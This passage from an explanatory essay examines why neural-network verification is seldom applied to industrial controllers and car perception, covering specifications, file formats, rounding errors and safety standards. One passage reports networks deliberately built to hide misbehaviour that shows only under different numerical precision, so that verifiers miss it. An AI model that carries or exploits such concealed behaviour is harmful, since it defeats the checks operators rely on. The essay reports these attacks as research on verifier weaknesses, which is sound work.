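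The regions are also tiny. In one example from Cordeiro and colleagues, the pictures are 28 by 28 pixels, and each pixel can change by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each of the 784 pixels can therefore vary over 2% of the scale, so the region contains 0.02⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻¹³³², of all possible pictures. That fraction overstates the problem, since nearly all possible pictures look like television static, but the regions leave out many realistic pictures too. Brightening a photograph by 5% of the scale changes every pixel by 0.05, five times the limit, though a person might hardly notice.

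Requiring robustness at every input would not work either. If a network gives different labels to pictures of a pedestrian and an empty road, the label has to change somewhere along any gradual blend of the two, and the network cannot be robust at that point. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a more recent version of the requirement that tolerates such changes only close to the boundary between two labels. This is more realistic, but it complicates both the requirement and the proof.

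### The data manifold

Engineers would like to require the network to behave correctly on every input it could really encounter. Researchers call this set of inputs the data manifold. It is usually a small part of the input space, and there is no reason to require any particular behaviour outside it, such as how a pedestrian detector labels an image of static.

The manifold matters more in verification than in testing. A tester who uses photographs from the road gets realistic inputs automatically. A verifier looks for the worst input that the condition P allows, and if P allows every combination of pixels, that input will very often be meaningless. The verifier's result is then correct but useless to the engineer.

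Cordeiro and colleagues note that in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of the manifold. The usual substitute is the union of small regions around the training images. It includes some unrealistic images and leaves out every realistic one that is not close to a training image. It can also be impractical to write down, because datasets contain thousands to hundreds of millions of items.

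The manifold of realistic inputs is harder to define for a controller, because the network's earlier outputs affect where the vehicle goes and therefore what its camera records. If a car drifts towards the edge of the road, its camera will record views that were rare in the training data, so a poor controller can create the unusual inputs on which it then fails.

### From "never above 60°C" to a formula

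Industrial processes rarely involve concepts as hard to define as "pedestrian", but engineers still have difficulty translating their requirements into properties that can be formally verified. Fink and colleagues give two typical requirements from control engineering at CERN, such as a functional requirement that the temperature should stabilise around 30°C and a safety requirement that it must never go above 60°C.

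Three kinds of specialist turn such a sentence into something a tool can check. A functional safety engineer works out the requirement from a risk analysis. A control engineer turns it into a concrete specification for the plant, such as a range of safe temperatures. A formal-methods expert then encodes this as equations or logical formulas, depending on the tool. They often have to repeat the process several times, and Fink and colleagues report that their different vocabularies commonly lead to misunderstandings.

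It is easy to see how. The natural formula for the safety requirement is

Tₜ ≤ 60 for every time step t.

The original sentence did not specify whether T is the true temperature or the sensor's reading. If the sensor can read one degree too low, the reading has to stay below 59. The formula also covers only the moments when the controller acts, so the temperature could exceed the limit between two steps. And many tools check a fixed number of steps, so "never" may become "not in the next 50 steps". These choices are all defensible, but the safety engineer who wrote "never" may not find out about them.

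The functional requirement is even easier to get wrong. In temporal logic, which formal-methods experts use for statements about time, □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". One might write "the temperature should stabilise around 30°C" as ◇(29 ≤ T ≤ 31). But a plant that passes through 30°C once on its way to 60°C satisfies that formula. The correct version is

◇□(29 ≤ T ≤ 31),

meaning that the temperature eventually enters the range and stays there. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, point out that one of the two best-known temporal logics, CTL, cannot express formulas of this kind. The other, LTL, can, but it cannot express the requirement that a robot must always be *able* to return to some place. The choice of tool can therefore limit which requirements an engineer is able to state.

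Even the word "safety" means different things to computer scientists and engineers. In computer science, a safety property means that something bad never happens. Sogokon and colleagues explain that safety-critical requirements in industry can also include deadlines, stability and the absence of oscillations. In an oil well, for example, the drill bit must not repeatedly stick and slip, because this damages the pipes. An engineer who asks for a proof of safety might get one that covers the limits on speed and pressure but not the oscillation.

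A requirement can also need to be negated before a tool can check it. Engineers at CERN wanted to know whether the cooling-tower network could ever choose a fan speed within a certain range. Verifiers prove statements about all inputs, so the formal requirement is that no input produces such a speed. The engineers hope for a counterexample, but anyone who saw only the tool's verdict would probably misread it as a failure.

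Fink and colleagues want tools that safety and control engineers can use directly. They cite NASA's FRET, which lets people write requirements in a restricted form of ordinary language and gives each sentence an exact meaning. Researchers used it for the debris-grabbing robot arm that Farrell and colleagues describe. But FRET's users must still decide which temperature they mean. Sogokon and colleagues find that industry still mostly relies on carefully worded prose.

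### VNN-LIB, the common file format

At the end of this chain, most network verifiers read the property in a format called VNN-LIB. The network itself goes into a separate file in ONNX, a format for exchanging trained models. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*, illustrate the format with an adaptive cruise controller that has three inputs and one output:

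0 ≤ x₀ ≤ 50,  −50 ≤ x₁ ≤ 50,  0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 150  ⇒  −3 ≤ y₀ ≤ 1

The inputs are the car's speed, its speed relative to the car ahead and the distance between them, and the output is the acceleration. This is about as simple as a requirement can be, yet the formula gives the permitted range as −3 to 1 and the explanation below it gives −1 to 3. One of the two must be wrong, and a verifier would have checked whichever version it was given.

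Cordeiro and colleagues criticise VNN-LIB 1.0 because it can refer to only one network at a time, and only to that network's inputs and outputs. An engineer could not use it to require that a small "student" network stay close to its "teacher", which would be a natural property to check for Waymo's distilled models. The usual workaround is to merge several networks into one file and verify that, but nobody deploys the merged file.

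VNN-LIB is also verbose. It has no notation for a whole image, so each pixel needs its own upper and lower limits. A robustness formula that fits on one line on paper takes a couple of thousand lines for a 28-by-28-pixel image. Users must also negate the property by hand, because the file has to describe a counterexample. If they forget, the verifier searches for inputs that satisfy the property instead of inputs that violate it, and few people would notice the mistake among so many lines.

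The most basic problem is that VNN-LIB 1.0 never had a formal definition of its grammar or its meaning. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) reports that different tools read incompatible variants of the 1.0 format. Without a definition, nobody could prove that a tool interprets its input correctly.

Version 2.0 fixes much of this. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced it in December 2025, together with software libraries for reading it. The new version can describe several networks, each with several inputs and outputs, as well as the values in hidden layers. Users must state the type of number, such as 32-bit floating-point. It also has a formal grammar and an exact meaning, which its designers checked in Agda, a program for writing machine-checked proofs.

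One gap remains because the meaning of a VNN-LIB file depends on the ONNX file that accompanies it, and ONNX still has no formal definition. Roy and colleagues deal with this by listing what any network format must provide and defining VNN-LIB in terms of that list. In 2024, a group began writing a formal definition for part of ONNX, but it had not announced a release date by 2026. Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB should prevent many misunderstandings between people and tools, but it does not make it easier to decide what to prove.

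### The embedding gap

Engineers think in metres and degrees, but networks usually receive numbers rescaled to a range such as 0 to 1. *Vehicle*, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, calls the resulting difficulty the embedding gap and illustrates it with a simulated car in a crosswind.

The car drives along a straight road that extends 3 metres to each side of the centre line. The wind speed changes by at most 1 unit per time step, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25 metres. A network receives the current reading p and the previous reading q and changes the car's sideways velocity by an amount v. The aim is to prove that the car never leaves the road.

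The proof has three parts, which Daggitt and colleagues state as lemmas:

1. Any controller with a certain property Φ keeps the car on the road.
2. Any network with a certain property Ξ yields a controller with property Φ, once the program has converted its inputs and outputs.
3. This particular network has property Ξ.

For the first lemma, the researchers found a suitable Φ: whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre,

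|v + 2p − q| < 1.25.

They proved in Agda that this is enough, by induction over the time steps, so the result holds for any number of steps. The third lemma is an ordinary open-loop problem for a network verifier.

The second lemma falls between the two kinds of tool. The program converts each reading from the range −4 to 4 metres into a number from 0 to 1, so that p = 8x₀ − 4 and q = 8x₁ − 4. The limit of 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625, and a violation of Φ on one side becomes

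16x₀ − 8x₁ + y ≤ 2.75,

where y is the network's output. Nothing in this inequality indicates that it has to do with a road, so a control engineer could not easily review it. It is also fragile. If a colleague later rescaled the readings from the range −5 to 5 metres, the old query would still run, but 0.90625 would now mean 4.06 metres. The tool would go on answering a question that nobody meant to ask.

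Yes-or-no inputs cause a related problem. A program might represent a switch as an input x that is 1 for on and 0 for off. An exact query would restrict x to these two values, but each such input can double the number of cases, so users usually let x take any value from 0 to 1. A proof for the whole interval still covers both ends, but the tool may reject a good network because of a failure at 0.97, a value the switch never takes.

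Daggitt and colleagues designed Vehicle, a language that addresses the embedding gap. The user writes the requirement once, in metres, along with the conversion. Vehicle's compiler then produces the inequalities for the verifier, a training target for the network and a statement that Agda can use in the larger proof. It also checks that the dimensions of the data match before anything runs.

CAISAR, from the French institute that developed PyRAT, can send the same requirement to many verifiers, handle several networks and apply a property to every item in a dataset without listing the items in the specification. Vehicle connects to far fewer verifiers, but Cordeiro and colleagues, who include developers of both languages, know of no other language that handles the conversion between physical quantities and network inputs. An engineer who needs both this conversion and CAISAR's range of verifiers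 currently has to choose between them.

### Control tasks with clear requirements

The specification argument is much weaker for controllers than for cameras. A process engineer knows the highest and lowest safe levels in a tank, and a control engineer knows that a quadrotor should hold its height. The designers of the aircraft collision-avoidance system wrote properties that verifiers still use. At ENEOS, operators had adjusted the two valves by hand for years, so the company could presumably have stated the acceptable range for the liquid level, and the lack of a requirement probably wasn't what prevented a proof.

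A clear requirement can still be too weak to be worth proving. Demarchi and colleagues use the example of a cruise controller whose output must stay within a permitted range. A controller that always accelerated at the maximum rate would satisfy this requirement, and an engineer could guarantee it with one line of code that limits the output to that range. Useful requirements usually involve the plant, so verification tools have to handle the feedback between the plant and the controller.

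### Requirements for the whole vehicle

For perception, Seshia and colleagues suggest a way around the problem: "when the problem is too hard, perhaps we should change the problem". Engineers should specify the behaviour of the whole system and leave the detector without a specification of its own. A car should keep a minimum distance from every object while it is moving, or in temporal logic,

□(dist(vehicle, obstacle) ≥ d_min).

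This contains no pixels and no definition of a pedestrian.

Traffic law could supply such requirements, but it was written for people. Sogokon and colleagues give the example of a driver's duty to take "reasonable care", which depends on social norms. Engineers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, replaced this duty with five mathematically defined rules, including not to hit anybody from behind and not to cut in recklessly. Critics objected that the rules allow a car to be in an accident as long as it is not at fault. In aviation, one research team formalised three short passages of the British rules of the air, which run to some 15,000 words.

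Engineers can also use a requirement for the whole vehicle to work out how accurate the perception system needs to be. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses a benchmark in which a simulated car has to stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle. At full braking the car slows by about 7.9 metres per second every second, so it needs 25.2 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. Suppose it brakes fully once its estimate of the distance falls to 30 metres. Because it travels 1 metre between decisions, it can overestimate the distance by up to 3.8 metres and still stop in time. That limit is a precise requirement on the perception network, and writing it doesn't require a description of what an obstacle looks like.

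But a proof would have to show that the estimate is this accurate for every image the camera might take of an obstacle at that distance, so the hard part becomes defining that set of images. *VERIFAI* (2019), a toolkit for checking AI-based systems against system-level requirements, gets its images from a simulator, so it can find failures but cannot prove that there are none.

Engineers can also write partial requirements for perception itself. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) cites the fatal 2018 accident in Tempe, Arizona, in which several sensors on an Uber test car detected a pedestrian but the software kept changing its classification of the object. A rule that an object must keep the same label over time would have caught this. As with Waymo's flooded road, the rule works because it uses the software's own output. It would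 not catch a system that consistently labelled a pedestrian as a plastic bag, or one that never detected the pedestrian.

### Generators in place of definitions

Another response is to describe the possible images with a program that produces them. Suppose a generator G turns a description of a scene, s, and some further variation, z, into an image. The requirement on a network f becomes

for all s and z: P(s) ⇒ Q(s, f(G(s, z))).

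Both conditions now concern positions and distances, and pixels appear only inside the calculation. Girard-Satabin and colleagues propose using a simulator as G. Because the simulator places the pedestrian in the scene, nobody has to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea in a closed-loop proof. (The lead author is Sydney Katz. Guy Katz led the work on Reluplex.) A small aircraft taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second, with a camera on its right wing. From each image, a network estimates the distance p from the centre line and the heading error θ, and a rule sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ. Specifying the inputs directly would have required defining all the pixel patterns that look like a runway.

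They trained a generator on 10,000 images from a flight simulator instead. It produces an image from p, θ and two extra numbers, which account for details such as where the dashes of the centre line fall. The generator and controller together form a single network with four inputs. The researchers divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells, computed the range of steering angles for each cell and worked out which cells the aircraft could enter next. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway unless it starts near the edge and points outwards, or has a large heading error. It also ends up near the centre within 16 seconds from a wide range of starting positions.

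The proof covers the images that the generator can produce, and the researchers had a good deal of influence over which images those were. After their first results, they found that extreme values of the two extra numbers often gave images with visible flaws, so they reduced the range from ±1 to ±0.8. Reducing the range was reasonable, but it also changed the requirement. The images are also much simpler than the originals. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) notes that the originals were colour pictures of 200 by 360 pixels, or 216,000 numbers, while the controller and generator work with greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels, or 128 numbers.

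To measure how much the generator leaves out, Katz and colleagues searched for the closest generated image to each training image. The test showed that an alternative generator had failed to learn parts of the centre line. But the training images all came from one 200-metre stretch of a simulated runway, so a good score provides no evidence about other runways or about rain. Even on that stretch, the closest generated image is only similar to the real one. A proof of local robustness around every generated image, which allows for small pixel changes, could cover the difference, and Katz and colleagues suggest combining this with the generator in future work. Local robustness might be more useful in this role than it is alone.

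By September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues had applied the approach to emergency braking. They object that the extra numbers in earlier generators have no physical meaning, so nobody can tell what conditions a proof covers. Their own generator replaces them with physical quantities such as lighting. The colour version has only 29,000 parameters, yet it reproduces new images better than an older generator with 3.86 million, scoring 0.82 against 0.49 on a common measure of structural similarity where 1 is a perfect match.

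They divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. The next table shows what they proved with an older greyscale generator and with their own colour generator.

| | Older greyscale generator | New colour generator |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to new images | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| Cells proved safe | 6,536 | 4,677 |
| Cells with a failure | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Undecided | 0 | 1,825 |
| Computing time (GPU-hours) | 1,043 | 550 |

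The greyscale result settles every cell, including the 38% that the best earlier method had left open. However, it covers images that reproduce the average brightness of the scene but lose most of its structure. The colour result is more informative, although nearly all of its undecided cells had not yet been analysed. The researchers had also replaced the benchmark's perception network with a simpler one. A network of the original type and size had less than half the simpler network's error in estimating distance, but in about ten GPU-hours they could verify only 10 cells with it, compared with 120 for the simpler network.

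Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their generator on simulated images, and no formal guarantee connects it to a real camera. The generator's images are also only 32 by 32 pixels and show a single stationary obstacle. A generator for city streets would need inputs for everything that can appear there, and Seshia and colleagues doubted that anyone could list it all.

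## Explanation four: the proof is not about the program that runs

An engineer with a clear requirement and a finished proof can still know less than expected about the machine, because most verifiers analyse an idealised network that computes with real numbers, without rounding. The machine runs a compiled program that rounds after nearly every operation, and it may be using a later version of the weights. Cordeiro and colleagues call this difference the implementation gap. They observe that most publications on network verification implicitly assume that a guarantee about the idealised network extends to the program.

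Small numerical faults in ordinary software have caused serious accidents. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) cites the loss of a $370 million rocket after an error in converting between number types.

### From the trained network to the processor

Developers usually train a network in a library such as PyTorch, using 32-bit floating-point numbers, which store a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. They then export the network to an ONNX file for the verifier. The program that runs on the machine may come from that file or from a separate translation of the original network.

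Errors can first enter during the export, which Cordeiro and colleagues describe as largely manual and unverified. ONNX's loose definitions add to the risk. The researchers found that its documentation said only that the convolution operator "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output", and that it referred readers to other libraries for further details of some operators.

A compiler or runtime library turns the network into machine operations, and it can often choose between several algorithms for the same layer. Winograd's method, for example, computes a convolution faster than the direct method and would give the same result in exact arithmetic, but its rounding errors are larger. On a GPU, the choice can even vary from one run to the next.

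Compilers also fuse layers to save time. Suppose two consecutive layers each multiply their input by 1.3. A computer that keeps two significant digits turns an input of 1.8 into 2.3 and then into 3.0. A compiler might multiply the two weights in advance and round the product to 1.7, and the same input then gives 3.1.

The order of additions matters too. With three significant digits,

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100,

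because 100.4 rounds to 100 both times. If the computer adds the small numbers first, it gets

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101,

because 100.8 rounds to 101. Real formats keep more digits but behave in the same way. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which equals 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. An ONNX file does not specify the order of additions. A GPU divides a long sum among many processing units, and the order in which it combines their results can change between runs, so even the same program on the same chip may give slightly different outputs.

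The largest numerical change is usually quantisation, which replaces the weights with short integers to save memory and power. With 8 bits, a developer might represent weights between −1 and 1 as multiples of 1/127. A weight of 0.3 then becomes 38/127, or about 0.2992. A single weight can be off by as much as 0.004, tens of thousands of times the rounding error of a 32-bit number. A neuron with 100 inputs of size up to 1 could be wrong by almost 0.4. A proof about the original weights provides little assurance about a network that has changed this much.

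### How often rounding breaks a proof

Jia and Rinard (2020) demonstrated this problem in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, to prove local robustness for 64 images, then ran the networks with five convolution implementations available in PyTorch. In 82 of the 320 combinations of image and implementation, they found a slightly altered image that the program classified differently, although the verifier had ruled this out. The Winograd implementation accounted for 32 of the 82.

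The failure rate for ordinary proofs is probably much lower than 82 in 320, because Jia and Rinard adjusted the brightness of each picture until the network was only just robust. CROWN, an early bound-propagation verifier they also tried, could not prove robustness for any of the adjusted pictures from one of their two datasets. Its looser bounds happened to leave some room for rounding error.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) provides better evidence about normal use. Murray tested certificates for three ordinary image classifiers and found that rounding could invalidate them, but only for changes to the picture of about two millionths or less. For changes of the usual size, between 0.14 and 0.3, his search found no certified test picture that the program got wrong.

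The results are very different if somebody designs the network to exploit rounding. Murray altered the weights of the same classifiers so that their rounding errors grew about a million times larger. The classifiers lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, but up to 8% of their certificates were false. Szász and colleagues built networks that behave normally in one computing environment and misbehave in another. One of them classified 98% of test pictures correctly at one numerical precision and almost none at another. The team tested ten verifier configurations, including several based on the methods behind alpha-beta-CROWN, on four kinds of network, and each configuration missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of them.

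Zombori and colleagues had earlier built networks with hidden behaviour that a verifier can miss if it neglects numerical precision. Szász and colleagues explain that this attack exploited rounding inside the verifier, while theirs exploits the difference between the ideal network and the deployed one, so a more accurate verifier of the ideal network would not help. A plant operator who trains a controller in-house has little reason to worry about such attacks, but one who buys a controller and relies on a verifier to decide whether to accept it has more reason to worry.

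Rounding also affected the 2025 VNN-COMP competition. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the organisers found inputs that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. They therefore published two sets of results, one strict and one with a tolerance of a millionth, according to Kaulen and colleagues. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants that the only change in the ranking was that the tools in fifth and sixth place had swapped. The tolerance raised the number of wrong answers from none to 19 for NNV and from two to 20 for CORA, while alpha-beta-CROWN still had none. Some of the additional "wrong" answers may have been correct proofs, since an input that came within a millionth of violating a property now counted as a counterexample.

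Cordeiro and colleagues also cite two much larger differences, but neither measures the effect of rounding on a finished network. One group of researchers found a 2.9% difference in accuracy when they repeated the same training run on different platforms. Another found a 6% difference for a whole image-recognition pipeline, including noise from the camera and its image-processing software. The 6% figure may matter more for a car, because a proof about the network alone leaves out the camera as well as the arithmetic.

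### Verifying the code itself

The obvious solution is to verify the program instead of the idealised network. Engineers already have tools that check C code for bugs or prove it has none, and these tools model rounding exactly.

One example from Manino and colleagues shows what such a tool can find. SoftSign is a simple function that some networks use in place of the ReLU:

s(x) = x / (1 + |x|)

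The softsign function, x/(1 + |x|), always increases with x, so an engineer might want to prove that a larger input never gives a smaller output. This property fails in 32-bit arithmetic, where an input of 15 gives 0.9375 but an input of 15.000003 gives 0.93749994. A verifier that used real numbers would prove the property, but the proof would not hold for the program that runs. Such a small drop would not matter for most controllers, but a tool has to analyse the rest of the network to check that later layers do not amplify it.

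Existing tools can rarely verify the code that implements a neural network. Manino and colleagues ran eight leading software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, from single functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average the tools gave the right answer in 11% of cases and a wrong one in 3%, and reached no verdict in the rest. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

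The difficulty comes mainly from the number of operations. A layer that connects 100 neurons to 100 others needs about 10,000 multiplications and as many additions. An ordinary network verifier treats all of these as a single linear step, and only the 100 ReLUs can force it to consider separate cases. A software verifier has to account for rounding in each of the 20,000 operations, which makes every one of them slightly nonlinear. It also has to model memory and library functions. Supplying missing definitions of functions such as the hyperbolic tangent made no visible difference, although Manino and colleagues had suspected that these gaps were holding the tools back.

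The tools may improve, as most of them got much better within a year after the same team released an earlier version of the benchmark. The newer version had a smaller effect, and the gap between one layer and a useful network is still large.

### Verifying quantised networks

Quantisation can help with verification, even though it invalidates a proof about the original weights. Integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as no sum overflows, so the verifier and the machine can perform the same calculation. The developer has to verify the network after quantising it.

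Verifying a quantised network requires different methods. Suppose a neuron divides a number z by a step size s and rounds the result to the nearest integer q. A mixed-integer program can describe this as

z/s − 0.5 ≤ q ≤ z/s + 0.5, where q is an integer.

A ReLU gives the solver two cases, but an 8-bit neuron can have up to 256 output values, so the search can become much larger. Other tools represent each number as a string of bits and each operation as a logic circuit.

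The extreme case is a binarised network, in which every weight and every signal is +1 or −1. If a neuron has three inputs with weights of +1, it outputs +1 when at least two of the inputs are +1, or in logical terms when

(a and b) or (a and c) or (b and c).

Verifying some binarised networks is a purely logical problem that involves no rounding. Jia and Rinard point out that verification of such networks is sound and complete. Developers still have to train a network that works well with such coarse numbers. The traffic-sign networks in VNN-COMP are binarised, and they were mostly not robust.

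### Errors in the verifiers

A verifier is a complicated program too, and it usually works in floating point. Jia and Rinard note that users had observed occasional wrong results from both Reluplex and MIPVerify. The 2026 competition showed that simple programming mistakes can cause many more wrong results.

One remedy is to test verifiers on problems with known answers. VNN-COMP has two such benchmarks. In one, the organisers encode 100 logic puzzles as networks, and exactly 50 of the puzzles have a solution. In the other, every property has a hidden counterexample, so any claimed proof probably indicates a bug. Manino and colleagues obtained some of their answers by brute force, which is practical for a function with a single 32-bit input.

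Such benchmarks are good at exposing mistakes, but a tool that passes them may still be wrong about a different network. An independently checked proof gives stronger assurance because it covers the particular result the engineer wants to use. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, can produce a proof for a separate checker to verify. Marabou's own checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding could in principle affect it too. The checker by Desmartin and colleagues uses exact arithmetic, which avoids this problem but makes it slower.

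Even a checked proof can be about a different program from the one that runs. The certificates that Murray refuted came from a formally verified tool that computes in exact arithmetic. They were correct for the idealised network, but the classifiers ran in 32-bit arithmetic.

Murray's own certifier accounts for this rounding. He developed it with the help of AI tools, including Claude Code, and checked the theory in Rocq, a program for writing machine-checked proofs. But the certifier itself is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. He compared its output with that of the older verified tool and confirmed that it rejected every known false certificate, but a programming error remains possible.

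### Updates

A retrained network needs a new proof, and running the same training program again would not reproduce the verified network. Training usually starts from random weights and processes the data in random order, and parallel execution adds further variation. The operator therefore has to keep the exact file that the tool verified and make sure the machine runs it.

How much this matters depends on how much computation a new proof takes. A developer could automatically verify every update to networks as small as those for aircraft collision avoidance. A company that updates its cars every few weeks would find it hard to repeat an analysis like the emergency-braking one, which took hundreds of GPU-hours, for each update, especially if a failed proof meant retraining and starting again.

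A developer can sometimes reuse part of an old proof by bounding the difference between two networks. Xiang and Shao (2023) used this idea in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems* to save computing time. They replaced a controller with a smaller network, computed a guaranteed limit on how far apart the two outputs could be, and analysed the loop with the smaller network. Because the analysis included this limit, the result also covered the original controller. This made verification much faster in a test on adaptive cruise control.

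The same reasoning could work for an update. Suppose an old network's output never exceeds 0.8, the safety limit is 1, and a tool proves that the new network always stays within 0.1 of the old one. The new output can then never exceed 0.9. Feedback makes the calculation slightly harder, because the difference acts on the plant at every step. In the earlier tank example, the controller halved the deviation each time. With an extra error e of at most 0.1, the loop becomes

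xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + e,

and the deviation settles to within 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2. If the loop did not reduce deviations, the errors could add up without limit.

The hard part is proving that the two networks are close, because the tool has to analyse both at once. The proof is most likely to succeed when the weights have changed only slightly. A network retrained from scratch may differ widely from the old one wherever training data is scarce, even if both work well.

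### When a safety margin is enough

For a small controller, the best reply to the rounding argument is to treat rounding as one more bounded error. If the machine's output can differ from the ideal output by at most E, an engineer can prove that the ideal output meets a requirement stricter by E.

Control engineers have long dealt with rounding this way. *Automated Formal Synthesis of Digital Controllers for State-Space Physical Plants* (2017), for example, describes a method for designing ordinary digital controllers that accounts for rounding and for errors in the plant model.

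For a neural network, the calculation starts with a single neuron. When a computer multiplies n inputs zᵢ by weights wᵢ and adds the results, the rounding error is at most

((1 + u)ⁿ − 1)(|w₁z₁| + … + |wₙzₙ|),

where u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006, for 32-bit numbers. (This ignores a minute extra term for numbers very close to zero.) Murray uses this standard result because it holds for any order of addition, so nobody needs to know how the compiler or GPU arranges the sum. If a neuron has 64 inputs and the absolute products add up to at most 10, the error is below 0.00004.

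Later layers can amplify the error. Suppose a network has three layers, each of which adds an error of up to 0.00004 and can multiply an incoming error by up to five. The error is at most 0.00004 after the first layer, 0.00024 after the second and 0.00124 after the third. If a valve must never open beyond 0.8 of its range, proving a limit of 0.79 leaves ample room for this error, which is probably smaller than the precision of any real valve.

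Proofs about the whole loop can also allow for small errors of this kind. *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations* (2025) explains that, under the conditions behind Lyapunov and barrier functions, small controller errors still leave the plant close to stable or safe behaviour. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) starts from a controller designed to withstand errors up to a set bound and replaces it with a network proved to stay within that bound. The bound covers the difference between the network and the original controller, but an engineer could reserve part of it for rounding.

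However, the margin has to be calculated. Jia and Rinard warn against proving robustness for changes of 0.1 and then claiming it for 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the real error is so small. Murray's altered classifiers support the warning. A bound computed from their actual weights revealed large rounding errors, and his certifier certified none of the networks at the usual size of change.

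For the bound to hold, the machine must also round each operation in the standard way, no number may overflow, and the program must compute ordinary sums of products, which rules out Winograd's method. The verifier's own rounding must be conservative too. An engineer can usually establish all this for a small network on a known processor.

An error margin is harder to apply when the network chooses between options. In the collision-avoidance system, two advisories may have almost equal scores, so a tiny rounding error can change the turn from left to right. A closed-loop proof can allow either advisory whenever the scores differ by less than twice the error. If the aircraft is safe in both cases, rounding cannot make the proof wrong.

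Larger networks often lose more certificates to the margin, but size is not the only factor. In Murray's tests with 32-bit numbers, the share of handwritten digits with a certificate fell only from 95.7% to 95.5%. For a physics task with just 28 inputs, it fell from 83% to 77%, and for small colour photographs from 46% to 19%. Another classifier with the same architecture as the photograph network lost only about one percentage point, so the number of neurons cannot explain the larger drop. Murray attributes the difference to the size of the inputs compared with the changes that the certificate has to cover. He recovered much of the loss by measuring the actual rounding error against a 64-bit run.

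With 64-bit numbers, rounding had no measurable effect, so higher precision is a practical solution for a small controller. Murray's method could not certify any input with 16-bit numbers. Chips designed for neural networks often use 16-bit or even 8-bit floating-point formats to save time and power, so the margin is likely to be least useful for the large perception networks that most need such chips.

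## Explanation five: standards, skills and incentives

For a small industrial controller, an engineer can often state a clear requirement, verify the feedback loop over a limited period and leave a margin for rounding errors. Yet ENEOS put its controller into service without such a proof, as far as the companies' accounts show. The simplest explanation may be that nobody required a proof and few people in the process industry know how to produce one.

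### How functional safety certification works

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the general standard for it, IEC 61508, and several industries have their own versions.

The work starts with a hazard analysis, in which engineers list what could go wrong, how often and with what consequences. Suppose a reactor would overheat dangerously once every ten years if it had only its ordinary controller, and the operator can tolerate this once every 5,000 years. The plant then needs a safety function, such as a separate system that cuts off the heating. This system may fail on at most

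10/5,000 = 0.002

of the occasions when the plant needs it. IEC 61508 sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels, of which level 4 is the strictest. Level 2 covers failure probabilities from 0.001 to 0.01, so it applies here.

Engineers can use the records of similar relays to estimate how often a relay will fail. Software does not wear out, but it fails whenever it receives an input its designers handled wrongly, and nobody knows in advance how common those inputs are. IEC 61508 therefore prescribes development techniques, with more demanding ones at higher safety integrity levels. *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*, a page from the British standards body BSI on a draft of the next edition, describes the same approach. Developers must also trace every safety requirement to the design, code and tests that deal with it.

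### Where the chain breaks for a trained network

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report on AI in safety functions. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report offers guidance, not requirements, and explains why a trained network does not fit this process.

Developers cannot trace requirements in the usual way, because training data replaces the written specification and no particular weights carry out a given rule.

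Safety measures are also no longer separate in a neural network. In ordinary software, engineers try to give each hazard its own countermeasure, which they can test independently. But a developer who adds pictures of construction zones to a network's training data may change how the network responds to cyclists, because both responses depend on the same weights.

Measures of test coverage also mean little for neural networks. IEC 61508 includes tests that together run every statement and every branch of a program. A typical network is a long series of multiplications and additions with hardly any branches, so a developer could report nearly 100% coverage after testing a single input.

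TR 5469 marks most of the software techniques in IEC 61508, including traceability, as applicable to AI. The marking for traceability is hard to reconcile with the report's explanation of why tracing is a problem. Its assessment of formal verification is less favorable: "Some level is possible, but hardly possible for the whole AI system."

A proof could repair part of the chain. Property 3 of the aircraft networks, for example, is a written requirement, and a verifier can check whether the finished network meets it without anyone knowing which weights produce that behaviour.

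The obligations also depend on what the AI does. TR 5469 distinguishes AI that makes decisions within a safety function from AI that is too well isolated to affect one. In the second case, engineers can apply the existing standards to the safety functions alone, and the AI may keep learning during operation.

The ENEOS controller probably belongs to an intermediate category, for AI that affects safety functions indirectly. The interlocks do not depend on the controller, but a bad controller would trigger them more often. If dangerous situations arise d times a year and the interlocks fail with probability p, an accident happens about d × p times a year, so a controller that doubled d would double the accident rate. The operator can monitor d by counting how often the interlocks act, which is much easier than proving a property of the controller.

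### Industrial plant

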